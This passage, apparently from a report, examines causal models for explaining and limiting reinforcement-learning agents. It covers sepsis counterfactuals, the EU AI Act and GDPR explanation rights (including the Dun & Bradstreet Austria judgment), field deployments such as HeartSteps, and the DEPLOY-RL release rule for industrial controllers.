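An explanation should also include relevant facts that the model lacks. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 courses of sepsis treatment and trained a new policy without data on glucose or diabetes. The new policy was worse than the original, but in about 10% of the courses, their counterfactual model predicted that a patient who died would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag recommend using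 such results to choose cases for experts to review, which is sensible because an expert can check the patient's chart for information the model lacked.

The choice of causal model can also affect who is blamed. Oberst and Sontag note that medical malpractice law uses a "but for" test, under which a claim succeeds only if proper care would have prevented the injury. In the earlier example where b reduces failures from 10% to 8%, the probability that b would have prevented a particular failure is between 20% and 100%. The Gumbel-max model gives 20%, which favours the person who chose a. A model with opposite luck gives 100%, which favours the person harmed, and the outcomes alone cannot show which model is right.

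Even knowing for certain that another action would have led to a better outcome would not show that the decision was wrong. Suppose a doctor chose a drug that works for 80% of patients over one that works for 50%, and it failed. The other drug might have saved this patient, but the doctor still made the better choice unless there was some sign that this patient was different. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that a sequence of actions can look suboptimal in retrospect even if the best possible policy chose it, and they state that their results do not suggest malpractice by the therapists. To judge the decision, a reviewer needs to know what the therapist or doctor could have known at the time and how well each option works for such patients. Trials can measure how well each option works without assuming that the same luck would have applied under a different action.

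## What European law asks of automated decisions

Someone who wants to know whether a decision could have gone differently may have a legal right to an explanation. The two most relevant European Union laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The GDPR protects people against decisions that computers make about them without human involvement. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Providers sometimes need causal evidence to comply with its articles on risk, oversight and explanation, although those articles do not mention causal models.

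### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act's main safety duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding on public benefits. The second is systems in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Devices Regulation. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains in *High-risk AI systems* that a system in the second group can be high-risk if the product law also requires a third-party assessment before sale. Most duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system, rather than the *deployer*, the organization that uses it, such as a hospital.

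Article 9 of the amended Act requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and to reduce them as far as is technically feasible. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall. Before release, it must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

The article sets no thresholds and does not specify whether a threshold should limit the average, the worst cases or the probability of a violation. But judging each hazard separately resembles giving each cost its own budget, because a low risk of one harm cannot offset a high risk of another.

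The provider has to estimate the risk of using the system, which depends on the effects of intervening. As in the hospital example, a hidden confounder in the records can make a policy that breaks a limit appear to meet it. Article 9 does not mention this error, but a metric that allows it is hard to call "appropriate to the intended purpose".

*Article 13* requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output, and that the instructions state the system's accuracy, its limitations and any known circumstances that could create risks. The instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider could arguably comply without building a tool that explains each action.

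Article 14 requires a design that lets people monitor the system, override it and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that oversight should, where appropriate, include built-in limits that the system cannot override. A shield and the local limit check in Google's cooling plants both fit this description. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties.

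Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance and identifies legal shortcomings in the article.

Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning while in use, because their biased outputs can become their future training data. Suppose 5% of benefit claims are fraudulent in each of two districts, but an agency investigates 80% of claims in one and 20% in the other. The agency will find fraud in 4% of all claims in the first district and 1% in the second. A system retrained on these figures would send even more investigators to the first district. A causal graph makes the mistake easy to see, because discovered fraud depends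 on both actual fraud and the rate of investigation.

### When the duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products.

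A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether daily retraining, as in BCOOLER, would count as such a change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

### Who can demand an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

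Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, even though Annex III lists it. It also excludes medical devices that are high-risk only through Annex I, and it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 86 matters only when someone has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 mainly extends the right to decisions in which a person also took part.

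The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026. But probably few people can use it before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

### The refused phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right to information about automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested very good credit, while the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy, which would mean the explanation was not faithful to the assessment.

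The GDPR entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her data, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which that value stays the same. To let her check these, the company would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held instead that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court,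 which decides how much CK may see.

The words "actually applied" legally require an explanation to be faithful to the model that made the decision. If a company trained a simple decision tree to imitate its scoring model and then gave the tree's reasons, it would probably fail to meet that requirement wherever the tree and the model differed.

### A claim about the formula or about the world

The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. The Court allowed this kind of input-change explanation but did not require it.

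Suppose a company gives one point for every €100 of monthly income and two points for every year at the current address, and requires 30 points. An applicant who earns €2,000 and moved in three years ago has 26. The company can truthfully tell her that she would have passed with an income of €2,400, and it can check this by changing one entry and recalculating. The statement is causal in a narrow sense, because it describes an intervention on the program's input, so the company doesn't have to account for hidden confounders or infer any chance factors.

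The same statement could be bad advice. If the applicant moves to another city for a job that pays €2,400, her new score is 24. Predicting this requires a causal model of her life, in which a new job can change her address. The statement also doesn't show that a higher income would have made her more likely to pay her bills.

The judgment concerns the data and procedure that the company used, so the narrow reading is better. That reading still leaves the company a lot of freedom in what it tells the applicant. She would also have passed if she had lived at her address for five years, and the judgment does not determine which of the two changes the company should tell her about.

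### Three systems compared

| | Plant controller | Treatment adviser | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely status | Not high-risk if it only saves energy | High-risk as a medical device | High-risk under Annex III |
| Limit under the AI Act | None of the duties above, unless high-risk | Acceptable risk, tested against the provider's thresholds | The same, with errors that affect people's rights included |
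| Explanation owed | To operators, if high-risk | To the hospital and its doctors | To the agency's staff and the claimant |
| Causal model for the limit | Useful | Causal evidence required, from a model or a trial | Useful against feedback loops |
| Causal model for the explanation | Not required | Not required | Irrelevant for applying fixed rules |

A plant controller is high-risk under Annex III only if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely to optimize performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. *Critical Infrastructure*, a European Commission page of examples, lists a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not software that forecasts electricity demand, because separate systems handle the core safety functions. The examples follow draft guidelines, on which the Commission was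 consulting until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026).

An energy-saving agent with independent limit checks and a conventional fallback would therefore probably not be high-risk. If a controller is a safety component of a machine, the Omnibus leaves its regulation mainly to machinery law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements there by August 2028. Even a high-risk controller would not trigger Article 86, but its operators would need to be able to interpret and override it. BCOOLER's engineers tested whether their networks predicted the right effects of changing a setting. Such tests need no causal graph and would be good evidence for a risk assessment.

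A treatment adviser like the vasopressin agent would probably count as a medical device. The patient would then have no right to an explanation under Article 86, and the GDPR right would not apply if a doctor really made the decision. Other law, such as national rules on consent to treatment, may still require one. Article 86 does cover systems listed in Annex III, and the Commission's *Essential Services* includes among these emergency-department software that ranks patients without a clinical assessment. It is odd that a patient could demand an explanation for her place in the queue when she could not demand one for advice about her drugs.

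The provider of the adviser needs to know what happens to patients when doctors follow its advice. It can estimate this from a randomized trial without a model of the disease, but estimating it from records requires causal assumptions. The Omnibus also lets the Commission relax some AI Act duties where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection, so the final requirements may be narrower.

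The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit, even when a case handler decides, or if it flags benefit claims for fraud checks. The Commission exempts a system that only summarizes medical reports for a case handler who must review them. Deployers must also tell people when high-risk AI is used in decisions about them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

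If an agency refuses a claim because the recorded income is above the legal limit, the rule and the recorded income explain the decision, and a causal model would add nothing. But if the agency uses an automated system to offer a service, such as private job counselling, to the people who would gain most from it, the agency needs causal evidence to justify its choices, because they depend on how counselling would affect each person.

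The duty to explain the system's "role" also raises a causal question. A claimant may want to know whether the case handler would have refused the claim without the system's recommendation, but Article 86 probably requires only a description of the procedure. An agency could learn more by having some case handlers decide without the recommendation and comparing the results, though this would show the recommendation's average effect, not its effect on one claimant's case.

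### Testing or explaining

One view is that tested performance protects people better than explanations do. The vasopressin agent is an example that supports this view. Its list of influential inputs was plausible, but nothing in it suggested that a randomized trial of earlier treatment would find no significant difference in survival. The Act partly reflects this view, since it requires testing for every high-risk system but requires information on explaining outputs only where applicable.

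In a manual for businesses, Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gives the main reason for explaining decisions, which is that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. Suppose a benefits system decides 99% of 100,000 claims correctly. The other 1,000 claimants receive a wrong decision, and the accuracy rate does not identify them. A claimant who learns that the agency recorded her income as €12,000 instead of €1,200 can spot the error at once. Similarly, CK could not have learned from an overall error rate that her explanation did not match her assessment.

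Whether trials or explanations matter more depends on who has the missing information. A claimant knows her income, but a patient in septic shock cannot know whether earlier vasopressin would help her, and her doctor may not know either. Regulators should therefore put trials first for systems that recommend treatment, while for benefits decisions a good explanation may be worth more than a small gain in average accuracy. The explanation has to be faithful, because if the agency gives the claimant a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, she will dispute the wrong thing in her appeal.

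## How far causal methods have been tested outside simulation

Almost no test results for causal methods come from real use. A 2023 survey by Deng and colleagues lists seven works that use causality to explain decisions and two that use it for safety, and none of the nine was tested on a live system.

### Counting the tests

The table below extends this record to 2026, counting each method once under the most realistic setting in which its researchers tested it. The later entries are the explanation experiment in the December 2025 survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues and three methods from 2026: CausalXRL, the counterfactual bounds of Lally and colleagues, and COL, which finds safe settings for a radio network.

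| | Toy problem or game | Simulator of a real system | Recorded data | Hardware testbed | Live system | No experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, 2023 survey | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, 2023 survey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation, 2025–2026 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two entries under recorded data used intensive-care records and the therapy sessions that Tsirtsis and colleagues analysed. Of the older safety works, Hart and Knoll's driving check was tested in a simulator, and the design principles against reward tampering were not tested experimentally. COL came closest to real use, with real 5G software but simulated phones.

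A different selection of methods from these 13 would give different numbers. Including Howard and colleagues' explanations of motorway driving, for example, would add one method to those tested on recorded data. The count leaves out methods that aim mainly at faster learning, such as Counter-Dyna. It also leaves out work by Briglia, who used a learned causal model to block risky actions and reports safer exploration. Briglia's project summary doesn't name the test environments.

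In a broader review, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) say they know of no deployed online agent that explicitly uses a causal graph to learn more efficiently, which supports the zero in the live column.

### Where reinforcement learning is in use

Reinforcement learning itself has a longer record of real-world use than causal methods do. Rawat audited the field evidence in March 2026 and found confirmed uses in nine areas: recommendations, notifications, advertising auctions, ride-hailing, stock ordering, video compression, chip design, language model training, and building cooling. Almost all came from a few large technology companies. In most of these uses, the agent controls one narrow part of an existing system, and the typical measured gain is one or two percent.

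Several of these companies rely on causal inference without calling their systems causal. When Facebook's system decides whether to send a notification, for example, it records the probability with which it made that choice. Importance sampling needs these probabilities, which the OVISS researchers had to estimate from doctors' decisions.

YouTube's researchers had to estimate the probability that the older recommenders in their logs would choose each video, because some of those recommenders did not choose at random. They used these estimates to weight the logged data, and capped the weights at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced the time people spent watching by 0.52%.

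A Chinese hotel chain was not permitted to charge guests different prices at the same time, so researchers could not randomize prices among guests. They tested a reinforcement learning agent at five hotels drawn at random from ten candidates, and compared each with a weighted combination of other Shanghai hotels. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8%. The agent chose an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30% from a table with one entry for each booking period and level of revenue so far. The table, which managers could read, is a faithful explanation of the discount policy and does not depend on a causal graph.

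Policy evaluation can still fail when the logged actions were randomized. Rawat simulated a shop whose customers come to expect discounts if they see them often. A standard method for estimating each policy's return, applied to a log of fully random discounts, ranked six candidate policies no better than chance (its correlation with the true ranking was −0.04). The best policy never offered a discount, so its customers stopped expecting one, which hardly ever happened under random discounts. When the log combined seven past pricing policies, the correlation rose to 0.70.

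### Randomization in a walking app

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, is an example of combining randomization with reinforcement learning in health care. According to Gazi and colleagues, it has been deployed four times. Rawat's audit found no confirmed case in health care, although it counts BCOOLER, which was also a field trial.

The first study used no learning agent. At each decision time, the app randomly chose whether to send an activity suggestion, with a 60–40 split, and researchers counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. They could then estimate the effect of a suggestion and how that effect changed over the weeks.

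In the second deployment, a separate agent for each person chose when to send walking suggestions. It learned from the step count after each decision and from an estimate of longer-term effects based on the first deployment's data. The researchers kept the probability of a suggestion away from 0 and 1. This probably meant fewer steps in the short run, but it kept the data useful for evaluating other policies. If the probability always stays between 20% and 80%, for example, no single decision can receive an importance weight above 5, whereas an action chosen with a probability of 1% could receive a weight of 100.

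If one agent learns from all participants, one participant's response changes what the app sends to another. Their data are then no longer independent, and ordinary confidence intervals can be too narrow.

For a fifth deployment, researchers have drawn a causal graph linking suggestions, use of the app and commitment to being active. They are using the graph to decide which information the agent needs and which early outcomes predict later ones. They can also simulate what happens if parts of it are wrong.

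### Obstacles to wider use

The most basic difficulty is obtaining the causal graph, because the same records often fit several graphs. Suppose that in a building's records, server load and fan power are independent once the room temperature is held fixed. The chain load → temperature → fan power implies this, but so does the same chain with both arrows reversed. Changing the fan power and checking whether the temperature changes would distinguish the two. The order of events also helps, so in reinforcement learning the direction of an arrow is often less of a problem than a hidden common cause. Gazi and colleagues describe one way to avoid relying on a single graph: assign probabilities to several and update them as data arrive. This helps only if at least one of those graphs is roughly correct.

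Causal variables can also be hidden in images or text. A camera records pixels, while a useful causal graph has variables such as "pedestrian" and "distance". Neural networks can learn to extract such variables, but Deng and colleagues warn that this generally requires assumptions about the domain. They also warn that learning the causal model can be harder than learning a good policy directly. People can instead choose the variables by hand, as in CausalXRL, but may leave out something important. Gazi and colleagues suggest using language models for text. A language model could read a participant's message that "my leg is sore today" and veto a suggestion to walk. As with doctors' vetoes, the system would have to record the reason, or the sore leg would become a hidden confounder.

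Computing time matters mainly for fast decisions. The ride-hailing company DiDi assigns drivers every two seconds, whereas BCOOLER had five minutes between decisions. Causal Bayesian networks combine a causal graph with probabilities. Briglia found that existing software for them scales poorly, handles continuous data badly and is hard to run in parallel. Briglia's replacement handles continuous data and processes many queries at once. An agent that used it to estimate future rewards learned from fewer samples.

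Conditions also change between deployments. HeartSteps was used first with sedentary adults in the Midwestern United States, then with people with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and then with people with obesity in the Southwest. The team also removed suggestions that did not work and changed the reward. A causal graph drawn for one version may lack variables that matter in the next. If only one mechanism has changed and engineers know which, a causal model lets them re-estimate that mechanism and keep the rest.

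Companies mostly deal with change by retraining. Facebook retrains its notification policy daily, and Alibaba retrains its stock-ordering policy about every six weeks. Retraining needs no causal graph, but the agent can adapt only after the change has affected its data. In clinical trials, researchers often have to fix the learning algorithm before the trial starts. Gazi and colleagues describe a simulator that researchers update after each deployment and use to choose the algorithm for the next one.

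The last obstacle is that researchers have no correct answer to check an explanation against. Even in simulation, according to Deng and colleagues, the causal mechanisms are often hidden inside a game or physics engine. Some newer test environments let researchers specify the causal graph. For example, da Costa Cunha and colleagues built 11 environments, including drug-dosing and pricing tasks with a known confounder. A hospital would have little reason to trust a method that fails these tests, but passing them doesn't show that the method can handle confounders nobody has identified.

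This obstacle applies less to explanations of policies, because an engineer can test them by changing the policy's inputs, even when the agent is already in use. Leaving such an explanation untested is therefore harder to justify than leaving untested an explanation of what would have happened to a patient.

### Release rules without a causal graph

An operator can also decide whether to deploy a policy by testing how it behaves rather than explaining it. For industrial plants, *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule with three outcomes: deploy the policy, refuse it, or abstain and leave the plant under a conventional controller.

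The operator first writes a *contract* that specifies the expected operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure rate (5% in the tests) and the fallback controller. Each run receives a score that combines limit violations, the worst outcomes and recovery time, and a run scoring below 0.8 counts as a failure. The procedure then has four steps.

1. Simulate the policy under conditions where it seems close to failing, favouring those that are likely under the contract.
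2. Use a neural network to turn the results into a predicted risk, p̂.
3. Calculate a margin q from 500 other policies, which fresh simulations have shown to be safe or unsafe. The error for an unsafe policy is 1 − p̂, and for a safe one it is zero. The margin is the 451st smallest error, so about 90% of the errors are no larger.
4. Deploy if p̂ + q is at most 5%, refuse if p̂ alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstain.

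With a margin of 2%, for example, the rule would give these decisions:

| Predicted risk p̂ | p̂ + q | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | Deploy |
| 4% | 6% | Abstain |
| 8% | 10% | Refuse |

Jang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that a policy is both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%. This limit applies to all the policies assessed, not only those deployed, so if the rule assessed 100 policies and deployed 20, ten of those 20 could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. If fewer than 50 of the 500 calibration policies were unsafe, the margin q would be zero and the rule would never abstain.

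The rule performed better in tests than its guarantee requires. On a simulated paper mill and a standard chemical plant simulation, 4.4% of the policies it deployed were unsafe, and it reached a definite decision on 88.6% of all policies. Without the option to abstain, 16.4% of deployed policies were unsafe. When Jang and colleagues adjusted the competing methods to decide on 85% of policies, 4.8% of the policies deployed by their rule were unsafe, compared with 7.2% for the closest competitor.

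The definition of unsafe depends on the score. Limit violations have a weight of 0.5, so a violation rate just under 40% would not by itself make a run a failure. An operator with a strict limit would need a different score.

The guarantee also depends on the contract matching reality. The unsafe share rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, but a plant might already be running an unsafe policy by the time its operator noticed the change.

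Another assumption is that the policy under test is like the calibration policies, which came from 18 training configurations with different random seeds. An engineer who trains 50 policies and submits only the one with the best simulated results violates this assumption.

The rule needs no causal graph, but its simulator must predict the effects of actions correctly. A simulator fitted to a log as narrow as BCOOLER's could make an unsafe policy look safe in every test. Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the real plant and running the policy in shadow mode, where it makes recommendations but controls nothing. Shadow mode can expose strange recommendations, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to them. To find out, engineers need a limited live trial with the old controller ready to take over.
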